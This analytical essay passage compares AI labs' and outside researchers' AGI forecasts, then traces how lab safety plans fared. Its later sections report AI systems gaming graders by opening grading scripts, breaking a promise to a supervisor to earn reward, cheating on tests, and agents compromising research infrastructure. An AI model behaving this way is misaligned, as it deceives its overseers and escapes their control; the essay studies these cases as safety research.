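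So outsiders overestimated how fast the economy would respond, but they expected much smaller changes than Amodei warned of. Lab leaders know how good the next model is likely to be, but they know much less about how a food distributor or a hospital will use it. Amodei seems aware of this. He told Patel in 2023 that fitting a chatbot into a company involves "mysterious frictions" that simple economic models leave out, but he allowed little time for them in his later warning about jobs.

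### When AGI would arrive

Legg has kept the same forecast date for longer than anyone else at a lab. In a 2011 interview, he gave human-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. He now gives AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

This consistency is impressive, but Legg may not be forecasting exactly the same thing as in 2011. By "minimal AGI", he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories or symphonies, three to six years later. In 2011 he didn't distinguish the two, and he called "human level" a rather vague term. If he meant something closer to full AGI back then, his even-odds date has slipped from 2028 to the early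 2030s.

The clearest contrast between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts dates from around the end of 2019. Half of OpenAI's staff bet that AGI would probably arrive within 15 years, though *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* describes the vote as mostly a fun way to bond. In late 2019, researchers in the wider field gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The 25-year gap comes partly from different definitions. OpenAI's Charter requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, while the survey required machines to do almost every task people can do. Still, AI has improved so much since then that 2035 now looks like a better guess than 2060 under either definition.

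The averages from the outsiders' surveys can also look much more solid than the opinions behind them, because the answers change a lot with the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024), 2,778 researchers put even odds on machines outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047. They gave 2116 as the even-odds date for machines being able to do every human occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it is 69 years later. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before.

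Lab leaders have given much closer dates. In 2020 Musk said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In late 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he predicted AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 and gave "100%" odds that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030. A 100 percent forecast gets the worst possible Brier score if it fails. In January 2026 he moved the date for beating any single human to the end of that year or the next.

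Gizmodo also quotes Amodei predicting at Davos in January 2025 that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on its own for hours, days or weeks.

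| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Even odds of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |
| OpenAI staff, about 2019 | Half expect AGI within 15 years | About 2035 | Open |
| Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, August 2023 | A model that talks like an educated person | August 2025 to August 2026 | Right |
| Musk, late 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
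| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | June to September 2025 | Right at Anthropic by his account, probably wrong for the industry |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Right in mathematics, doubtful in most other fields |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI before President Trump leaves office | January 2029 | Open, unless one accepts OpenAI's own announcement |

Anthropic's forecast about powerful AI is the closest to being settled. A system that proves conjectures people have worked on for decades is at least as good as a prize-winning mathematician. But OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers give them. If that doesn't change within a few months, the forecast will have been too early, but its error will be much smaller than that of the surveys of researchers, which seem to have been too late.

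The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, forecasts with great care, but its dates have still moved. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo and two colleagues moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and he and one of those colleagues moved theirs earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier still. The milestone in the group's model is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a better definition than "smarter than any human", because someone could at least ask the company which it would choose.

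### A small and hand-picked sample

The table has eight forecasts from five sources, and three of the forecasts come from Amodei or his company. A different selection could change the result. Adding Sutskever's 2017 emails would make insiders look much worse, since most of his forecasts came true years late or not at all, while leaving out Musk would make them look better.

The outsiders' record has the same fault when it relies on individuals. People still read Kokotajlo's essay because it turned out well, and hardly anyone remembers the other scenarios from 2021. The tournament is more reliable evidence because the organisers fixed its 172 questions in advance and checked every one that had an answer. Nobody has tested the labs' forecasts this way, so it isn't clear whether Amodei forecasts better than an average AI researcher or is merely quoted more when he is right.

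Insiders and outsiders also overlap. Brundage and Kokotajlo made their forecasts before OpenAI hired them, while Christiano made his after leaving. The surveys of researchers cover anyone who published at the main conferences, including many people at Google and other large companies.

A better test would ask both groups the same questions and have them answer with probabilities. The closest so far is a survey Anthropic ran in August 2026, but it compared the company's staff with the American public, not with forecasters.

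### Forecasts waiting for their test

In that survey, 91 percent of Anthropic's staff and 39 percent of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then.

The survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to 박정환's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would progress. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the typical employee's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1 percent in 2030, and the typical adult's implied 5.4 percent. Even the lower figure is about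 twice the normal rate. Both are probably too high, given how companies' own expectations have turned out.

Staff answers are not company forecasts, and people can disagree about what counts as "Nobel-level." The staff answered before OpenAI and Anthropic published their proofs that autumn, and some may now think the discovery has already happened. The questions about a person's own work will be easier to check, at least at Anthropic.

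*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the most recent outside forecast, from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

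In software, AI has already come close to the level the panel forecast for the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 80 percent of software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so most of the rise that the experts expected by December had happened within three weeks. This is a reason to suspect that the panel underestimates the pace of progress, but it doesn't show that 2050 is wrong, because software is only one of the occupations in the panel's definition of AGI.

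In his most recent forecast, in February 2026, Amodei told Patel that he was 90 percent sure of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. The panel's forecasts imply roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (80 percent times 25 percent), and so somewhat less by 2036. The two definitions differ, but a country of geniuses would presumably satisfy most of the panel's. If one exists by early 2036, Amodei's Brier score will be 0.01 and the panel's at least 0.64. If not, his will be 0.81 and the panel's at most 0.04.

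## What makes the labs' record look better or worse than it was?

Amodei's forecast of a country of geniuses can be scored for accuracy in 2036 because he gave it a probability and a deadline. Most of what the labs believed is harder to judge because outsiders have only a selective record of it. Admirers quote the remarks that came true, people forget what failed companies predicted, and many of the frankest documents are public only because Musk sued OpenAI. Not all of these distortions make the labs look better than they were.

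### A plan that was "right about everything"

In *OpenAI Wrote Their AGI Plan in 2018*, Dominguez (2026) shared 64 slides with newsletter subscribers and wrote that OpenAI had been "right about everything". Dominguez described the slides as an internal document that OpenAI never meant to publish.

That is probably wrong. Sutskever used the opening thesis, that near-term AGI "should be taken as a serious possibility", in a conference keynote in November 2018, which Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018) reported that week. The slides also repeat the writer Arthur C. Clarke's argument that experts have often dismissed inventions such as the aeroplane shortly before those inventions succeeded. Sutskever made the same argument to Nvidia's engineers that year, according to Martin, in *Reinforcement Learning ‘Really Works’ for AI Against Pro Gamers, OpenAI Trailblazer Says*. So the slides most likely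 come from one of Sutskever's talks or a colleague's version of one.

Dominguez lists four pillars: do hard things in simulation, transfer the skills to the real world, learn world models, and develop safety alongside new abilities. The first two describe Dota and the robot hand, and OpenAI's largest attempt at the third was Sora. OpenAI later ended all three projects. The safety pillar has lasted, but it isn't a prediction about how anyone will build AGI.

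None of the four pillars, as Dominguez describes them, includes language. An investor who knew only those pillars would have put money into game-playing agents and robots and missed ChatGPT. Today's models also practise in artificial environments, such as a mock code repository, before they do real work, so Dominguez could reply that the pillars cover them too. But only someone who already knew the outcome would read the pillars that way. The slides do mention GPT-1, and *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (Brockman, 2018) presented robotics, Dota and language together as products of simple ideas and a lot of computation. OpenAI was right about the computation, and language, one of the three projects, became the main route.

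Sutskever's lecture at MIT on 1 February 2018 has also gained admirers. In the questions afterwards, a student called the state of language generation abysmal, and Sutskever answered that simply training bigger and deeper language models would go surprisingly far. That was an excellent forecast, four months before GPT-1. But the lecture itself was about reinforcement learning, learning how to learn, and self-play. In its boldest passage, which he labelled speculative, Sutskever suggested that general intelligence might emerge from a society of competing agents, which should develop language, trade, politics and a justice system.

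That passage also looks more eccentric in hindsight than it was in early 2018, when self-play had just produced AlphaGo Zero and language models could barely write a coherent page.

*The 55-Slide Deck That Predicted AlphaFold, LLMs, and the Next Decade* (Dominguez, 2026) similarly praises a talk Hassabis gave in March 2019. Hassabis listed five open problems: unsupervised learning, memory, transfer learning, planning by imagination, and language. Dominguez calls this the exact research agenda that produced ChatGPT and Claude, but naming an unsolved problem is much easier than predicting what will solve it. Sutskever had already named three of the five in an email of February 2016, and Hassabis himself says the success of transformers on language surprised him. Hassabis was also too pessimistic about protein folding, which he said in the talk had a long way to go, less than two years before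 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2.

Memory can make the record look better in the same way. In a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Sutskever recalled "a very strong belief that bigger is better", according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener*. He believed that by June 2017, but in OpenAI's first months he thought ideas mattered more than big clusters.

### Labs that faded

Vicarious, a Californian start-up, had a theory of AGI as definite as DeepMind's. Its founders, Scott Phoenix and Dileep George, wanted to build software that worked much more like the brain than neural networks did. The Washington Times (2014) reported Phoenix saying that the company would eventually make a computer "that thinks like a person", except that it wouldn't have to eat or sleep. By the start of 2015, Vicarious had raised $70 million from backers including Mark Zuckerberg and Musk, according to Fortune (2015). Synced's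 *Vicarious.ai is Teaching Robots to See The World Like Humans* (2017) reported that the founders were confident they were on the right path.

Phoenix set out the theory in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. He defined a general intelligence as one that would learn the same concepts and abilities as a person if it had the same experiences from birth to adulthood. He compared AlphaGo to a frog, which catches flies far better than any human but can do little else. Vicarious's best-known result was a vision system that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, after seeing far fewer examples than rival systems needed. The company's first product was to be software that let robots do assembly and packaging work.

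Phoenix was right that the game-playing programs were narrow, and he was probably right that robots would find work in factories before homes. His main prediction failed, because language models trained on far more text than anyone could read have come much closer to general intelligence than any system modelled on the brain. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, agreed to buy the business, while George and a smaller team went to DeepMind. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 293*, called this a weird way for a long-established lab to end. Four years later Intrinsic moved into Google, according to Ticong, Ekpotu and Abdullahi (2026), in *Google Brings Robotics Startup Intrinsic In-House to Boost AI*.

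Work on the theory continued after the company ended. In February 2026 George left DeepMind to lead AGI research at Astera, a non-profit that has committed more than $1 billion over ten years to brain-inspired AI (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*).

Adept faded for nearly the opposite reason. David Luan, a former OpenAI executive, founded it in 2022 with two co-inventors of the transformer. They described general intelligence as a system that could do anything a person can do at a computer, and planned to build it by training a model to use software. That September, two months before ChatGPT, they showed a model that could search for houses or update a sales database by operating a web browser. Adept raised $350 million in 2023. In June 2024 Amazon hired Luan and much of his team and licensed Adept's technology. Adept said its original plan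 would have required raising much more money. Seven months later OpenAI released Operator, which also carried out tasks by operating a web browser.

Adept was right early about the direction, but most accounts of who foresaw agents leave it out. They also leave out Vicarious, which was wrong on its main point. If people remember only the survivors' theories, the survivors will look wiser than they were. Suppose 20 labs each back a different theory, and each theory has an independent 1 in 10 chance of being right. The chance that at least one lab is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. That lab's founders will seem to have had foresight, even if they chose their theory at random.

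The same selection happens inside a lab. In 2018 OpenAI was working on Dota, robots and language, and people now remember the language work. But choosing which projects to drop takes skill, and OpenAI dropped the other two faster than most companies give up a favourite project.

### Beliefs that raise money

In a July 2017 email with the subject line "The business of building AGI", Sutskever set out a theory of progress and used it to ask for money. He argued that breakthroughs depend on faster computers, so OpenAI should go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, for up to $12 million plus running costs. He also wanted it to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020 and lock down an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He ended by calling funding the biggest thing outside the team's control. OpenAI's published copy shows that he sent the email to two people, one of whom was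 Musk, the lab's largest donor. Sutskever may well have believed all of this, and he was right about compute, but a theory in which AGI came cheaply would not have supported his request.

The need for money also affected which results the founders wanted. In February 2016 Musk asked for something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people around the world would notice. On the night the Dota bot beat the professionals, he wrote that this was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. In his private journal for November 2017, which appears in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman hypothesised that fundraising would be in a "totally diff world" after the robot hand and the five-player Dota bot. A donor can more easily understand a bot that beats a champion on stage than a language model that summarises articles badly, even if the language model is the more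 important result.

In a report for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant argues that companies also use the idea of AGI to attract investors, sell software to businesses and recruit staff. He traces OpenAI's shift from promising "safe" and open AI to promising AGI, and suggests that the new promise was better for business. His best example is from 2019, when Altman was asked how OpenAI would make money. Altman said he had no idea, and that he had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return.

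Even so, Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman meant it. A cynic trying to attract investors would normally invent a business plan. Defenders of the labs usually go further and argue that people who stake money on a belief must hold it. Brockman applied this test to Musk in his journal, asking why Musk wouldn't risk his own fortune on AGI if he really thought it would arrive first and change everything. That is a little harsh, since Musk had by his own account supplied 70 percent of OpenAI's cash.

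Some of the early researchers gave stronger evidence that they believed their theory, because they took much lower pay to work on it. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, according to an email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, while OpenAI's founding team earned $275,000 plus some start-up stock. The leadership also acted on Sutskever's cost estimate. By January 2018 it was discussing a sale of a new cryptocurrency to raise $10 billion, the upper limit in his email, although Musk had warned that donors would "run to the hills" at that figure.

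People can stake money on a sincere belief and still be wrong. Zaremba, for example, went on to lead the robotics team that OpenAI closed. People who thought AGI was 50 years away also had little reason to join a lab, so even a lab full of sincere people will be more optimistic than the field.

### Bets that get the money

A prediction can also help to make itself true. In 2006 Mads Borup and three other sociologists reviewed research on how people talk about future technologies. They argued that a convincing promise attracts investors and researchers and gives them a shared plan, which makes the promise more likely to be fulfilled. They were writing about technology in general, but the scaling hypothesis fits their argument well, because each success made the next, larger model easier to fund.

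Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, similarly argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the computers available at the time, or lose because it doesn't. Researchers already had the main algorithm for training neural networks in the 1980s, but it needed a huge number of simple multiplications done in parallel, and the processors of the day did them one after another. Chips from the video game industry eventually solved the problem. Once neural networks had won, companies designed new chips around them, which made rival ideas relatively more expensive to try.

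A method can look better than another, even to a careful observer, only because a lab gave it more compute. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each loses about a tenth of its error with every tenfold increase in compute, as language models do. If a lab gives one of them a hundred times as much compute as the other, its error will be about 20 percent lower (0.895² is about 0.80), and an outsider may conclude that it is the better idea. A fair comparison requires measuring both at the same compute, which labs rarely do for an approach they have abandoned.

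McCaleb, who runs Astera, fears that the money now going into transformers will trap the field in one approach. That worry is reasonable for the years since 2020, but it explains much less about how language models got ahead. Training GPT-1 took one month on eight graphics chips. Vicarious had announced about $130 million in funding by around that time, and Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for all of 2018. Vicarious could easily have afforded to train GPT-1.

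Some bets failed even though labs favoured and funded them. Sutskever promoted self-play in 2017, and OpenAI gave Dota far more compute than it gave early language models. This produced a superb Dota player, but not a route to general intelligence. OpenAI also backed Sora, another bet that didn't work.

A better test of this worry is now under way. Silver's company, which plans to do without human data, raised the largest seed round in European history, according to Fortune (2026), and has been hiring researchers from Google DeepMind. If brain-inspired AI and learning without human data both make no progress after a billion dollars of spending on each, it will be harder to argue that they only lacked a chance. Their backers could still point out that OpenAI spends that much on compute in about a week.

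### What OpenAI has meant by AGI

OpenAI's target has changed along with its methods.

| When | Where | What OpenAI was aiming at |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Launch announcement | "Human-level AI", with no definition |
| June 2016 | Technical goals | An agent that does what its user intends in a wide range of environments |
| April 2018 | Charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work |
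| 2023 | Agreement with Microsoft, as reported | Systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits |
| July 2024 | Five levels | A ladder from chatbots to whole organisations, with AGI not marked |
| September 2026 | Launch of GPT-6 Astra | Probably the onset of AGI under the Charter's definition |

Each version suited a different need. The 2016 version was for researchers, who wanted a number to improve. The Charter's version describes a mission, and Brockman repeated it to Congress in 2018. In its written testimony, OpenAI also presented complex strategy games as a milestone. The version in the Microsoft agreement is part of a contract, so it had to be something an accountant could check.

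Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Apple earned $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, mostly by selling phones. A brilliant system that its owner gave away wouldn't meet a profit threshold. But the contract's definition, unlike a research definition, affected the companies' commercial rights. Microsoft's rights originally didn't extend to AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and a high profit threshold protected Microsoft. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration.

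OpenAI hasn't changed the wording of its Charter, but it seems to have changed how it applies it. In 2016 the lab wanted a robot that did housework, and the Charter, read literally, covers physical work too. OpenAI now thinks Astra probably meets the Charter's definition of AGI, though no robot can yet reliably clean an ordinary house. That claim makes more sense if the definition covers only work done at a computer. This may be a sensible definition, but it is narrower than OpenAI's original target, so using it makes the lab look as if it reached its goal sooner.

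Critics also change what they count as human-level AI, which makes the labs' record look worse. For decades people treated passing the Turing test as a sign of human-level AI, but when a model passed a version of it in 2025, few of them said that human-level AI had arrived. They had good reason, since the test turned out to be easier than it looked. But someone who forecast in 2015 that a machine would pass by 2025 still deserves full credit.

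### Private emails and public statements

Thanks to Musk's lawsuit, outsiders can compare what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other with what they published.

OpenAI's private and public statements about research mostly match. Sutskever privately admitted in February 2016 that AI lacked key ideas, and within four months the founders made a similar admission in an OpenAI post on their technical goals. He praised self-play in an email in June 2017 and in a talk at MIT the following February. Anyone who followed OpenAI's talks and posts closely would have known which methods it believed in.

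OpenAI's private emails are much more specific about dates and prices than its public statements. Sutskever gave both in an email in July 2017, but in November 2018 he said publicly only that near-term AGI was a serious possibility. He may have become less sure by then. Either way, OpenAI's public record looks more accurate than its private one because it contains no date that could turn out to be wrong.

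OpenAI raised far less money as a non-profit than it announced at its launch. A month before the launch, Musk told Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. The founders announced that sum, and by 2018 Synced was reporting that OpenAI had raised it. But in November 2017, according to Brockman's journal, Musk complained that the website named people who "haven't contributed". OpenAI said in 2024 that, as a non-profit, it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. It therefore did its early work with a small fraction of the announced sum, which makes the results more impressive and the announcement less so.

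OpenAI's record on openness is mixed. Altman told the press in 2015 that its work would be open source and usable by everyone. Within a month, Sutskever told the other founders that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as AI got closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". The founders didn't hide that they might share less later. When a Wired fact-checker asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted an answer saying that this might not be the best approach in the longer term, but the draft didn't mention recruitment.

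Musk's lawyers and OpenAI disagree about what Brockman's journal shows. Musk's lawyers quoted him writing that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a kind of for-profit company, and that if they claimed to be committed to the non-profit and then converted it within three months, "it was a lie". OpenAI responded by publishing more of the entry, in which Brockman explains why they should not make that promise. The company says they never did. The longer extract makes him look better, but it also includes a less flattering line, "the true answer is that we want him out", meaning Musk. Both sides chose their extracts to win a lawsuit, and the journal as a whole may give a different impression from either.

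Court cases have made far more of OpenAI's correspondence public than of DeepMind's or Anthropic's. Sutskever's missed forecasts from 2017 count against OpenAI because a dispute between its founders made them public. Hassabis and Amodei may have made forecasts that were just as wrong in emails that remain private.

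## What happened to safety plans built on these theories?

The labs' theories of the path to AGI also influenced what their safety researchers worked on. Researchers can't test a safety method on a system that doesn't exist yet, so they have to guess what kind of system someone will build and study how it might go wrong. When the labs changed course, parts of that work no longer applied to the systems they were building, though some of them became relevant again a few years later.

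### The cleaning robot and the reward model

In June 2016, when DeepMind and OpenAI were both training agents on games, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways a machine could cause an accident, using the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it (a side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). It might throw away somebody's phone because it can't keep asking people what is rubbish (a failure of oversight), or experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Habits that were safe in the office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

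The researchers gave the rise of RL as one reason to study these problems, and wrote that some of them "only make sense in the context of RL". The robot optimises only for what its reward function includes, so an engineer has to find a way to include every vase. Penalising the robot for changing its surroundings is an obvious fix, but a robot penalised for any change will also try to stop people from moving things.

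Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that engineers stop writing rewards by hand. They planned to train a separate network, the reward model, on a user's feedback until it could predict what the user wanted. An agent would then learn by RL to get high scores from the reward model.

The plan assumed that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. If a result is too hard for a person to judge, agents trained earlier can help. For example, someone training an agent to write a fantasy novel could have other agents summarise the plot and check the grammar.

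Leike and colleagues thought the plan's greatest weakness might be that agents would exploit errors in the reward model. They reproduced an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a reward model that no longer received new feedback. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed.

### What language models changed

Language models made much of this less urgent. A chatbot can learn by reading that putting a wet mop in an electrical socket is dangerous, so it never has to find out by trying. Penalties for disturbing a room also had little relevance to a program that only wrote text.

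Teaching a machine what people want also became easier. GPT-4, for example, did not need to be told that people value their vases. Leike and colleagues had suggested that the task might become easier if agents picked up ideas such as fairness while learning other things. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that language models already learn a lot about human values in pre-training.

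The reward model outlasted the kind of agent it was meant for. RL from human feedback uses the same design, with people comparing a model's answers instead of an agent's moves in a game.

Anthropic also hoped for a shift to "process-oriented" learning, which rewards a model for following steps that a human expert understands and approves, whether or not the result is right. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising way to train safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. But the reasoning models released 18 months later learned largely from outcomes. DeepSeek, for example, did not reward R1-Zero for the quality of its reasoning.

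### Reward hacking returns

A coding agent that is rewarded when a program passes its tests can earn the reward by fixing the program or by tampering with the tests. In 2018 Leike and colleagues called the known examples of tampering "somewhat contrived". Their example was a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code, and so in theory raise the score directly. But while OpenAI was training its reasoning model o3, unfinished versions looked for and opened the grading script in up to a third of attempts on some tests.

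That figure comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It tested whether a model does what its developers intend or what it thinks will earn reward. Either motive leads to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

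They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers double ones. In the other set the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the model has nothing to imitate. The researchers then measured how often each copy used single quotation marks:

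gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but was unreliable for the one trained to please users.

They applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single RL run, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. When the documents set users against leadership, the gap stayed about the same throughout, so the RL had made the model more sensitive to the grader specifically.

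A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when the documents reversed these preferences. An early version broke its promise 40 and 24 percent of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when they said that the grader rewarded finished tasks.

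This kind of honesty might disappear whenever the model predicts that it isn't being graded. The habit of guessing what the grader wants is also hard to remove by further training, because correct guesses get full marks. Penalising the cases that developers catch may only teach the model what they check.

The study covers one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the researchers needed many attempts to find documents that worked reliably. OpenAI also did not release these versions of o3, so the study can't show how often the models people use today behave like this. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same problem in newer models. For instance, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

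Escape from containment, another danger on the 2018 list, has also become a practical problem. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to train its models after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused RL for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release.

### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, the first author of the reward-modelling paper, who had moved from DeepMind. OpenAI gave the team until July 2027 and promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had "secured to date".

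The team planned to build an AI that could do safety research about as well as a person, make sure it was trustworthy, and then run it on a vast amount of compute to solve the rest of the problem. The plan applied the current bet on automated AI research to safety, three years earlier. It assumed that AI would at some stage be good enough to do research but not yet able to outwit its supervisors. It also relied on Leike's earlier assumption that judging a result is easier than producing it. If people can't tell sound safety research from research that is persuasive but wrong, running more copies of the AI will only produce more of both.

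OpenAI wrote in a footnote that other assumptions might fail too, including the assumption that its models could not detect and undermine supervision during training. The versions of o3 that opened their grading scripts had already done part of this.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the promised compute. The promise also covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added chips. If a lab's computing capacity grows 3.75-fold each year, as the spending and hardware trends used by Genewein and colleagues would imply, a fifth of one year's capacity is about 5 percent of the next year's.

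The episode is therefore good evidence of how firmly OpenAI held to its commitment, but little evidence of whether the plan would have worked, because nobody tried it with the promised resources.

OpenAI kept the idea after the team was gone. In September 2026, in the post about its research intern, it wrote that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. In 2023 the safety researcher had been the goal, but it is now one use of a system that OpenAI is also building to make its models more capable. In the same post, ten months before the Superalignment deadline, OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It added that it could not assume safety research would keep pace, a worry that many safety experts share, according to Fortune (2026).

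OpenAI has promised to slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe. That promise got a small test that August, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The compute that Astra-class models used for RL fell by 59 percent within a week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, showing that a lab can pause one model without doing much less research.

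### Two ways to plan

Anthropic's 2023 plan starts from uncertainty about how hard the safety problem is. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods such as human feedback are largely enough. In the intermediate scenario, disaster is possible but hard work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control an AI much smarter than people, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and persuade the world to stop. Anthropic spread its research over all three but put the most effort into the intermediate scenario, where it could make the most difference.

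This is a sensible way to hedge, but it requires knowing which scenario is real, and Anthropic conceded that the worst case might look like the best until very powerful systems exist. Reward-seeking could cause this confusion, because a model that behaves well only for its grader also passes the tests. Anthropic hoped to tell the scenarios apart by examining a network's internal workings, which it called a "big, risky bet".

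The plan also allows for much less uncertainty about the path to AGI than about the difficulty of safety. All three scenarios rest on Anthropic's belief that more compute makes models predictably more capable, and much of the research needs access to the largest models.

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) made their beliefs about the path to AGI explicit. Shah and Farquhar (2026) still called that paper the best statement of their team's overall vision in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

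| Assumption | If it is false | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps advancing by today's methods | If progress stalls, the plan matters less; if a new method wins, much of the plan no longer fits | See whether a rival method matches the leading models at equal compute |
| AI will not stop at human level | People can go on checking AI's work themselves | Compare AI with the best experts in each field |
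| Powerful AI may arrive by 2030, but nobody knows | Slower methods with stronger guarantees become an option | Follow trends such as METR's time horizons |
| AI may speed up AI research | There is more time to react than the plan allows for | Measure how much extra research effort improves software |
| Ability rises fairly smoothly with compute and effort | Models may have dangerous abilities that nobody has prepared for | Compare a new model's scores with a forecast made before training |

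If DeepMind is wrong that AI could surpass human ability, that powerful AI could arrive by 2030, or that AI could speed up research, the main result would be that it had prepared for dangers that came late or never. Its plan is much more fragile if a new method replaces the current one or if abilities jump suddenly. Shah and colleagues wrote that their approach would fail "relatively gracefully" if progress stalled, but that a new paradigm would force them to reconsider it fundamentally.

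However, their definition of the current paradigm is very broad, covering any use of growing compute and data for learning and search, including AlphaGo. David Silver's plan to train AI without human data would therefore probably count as a continuation, even though it could stop much of the safety plan from working. A system that never learned from people might not reason in any human language, so supervisors couldn't read its reasoning. An AI that keeps learning after release, as Richard Sutton wants, would also gradually become different from the system DeepMind had tested. A regulator should ask whether each safety method still works on the newest systems, not only whether the paradigm has changed.

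Faster research is harder to check. Shah and colleagues use a model in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If A is the efficiency of AI software, then

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

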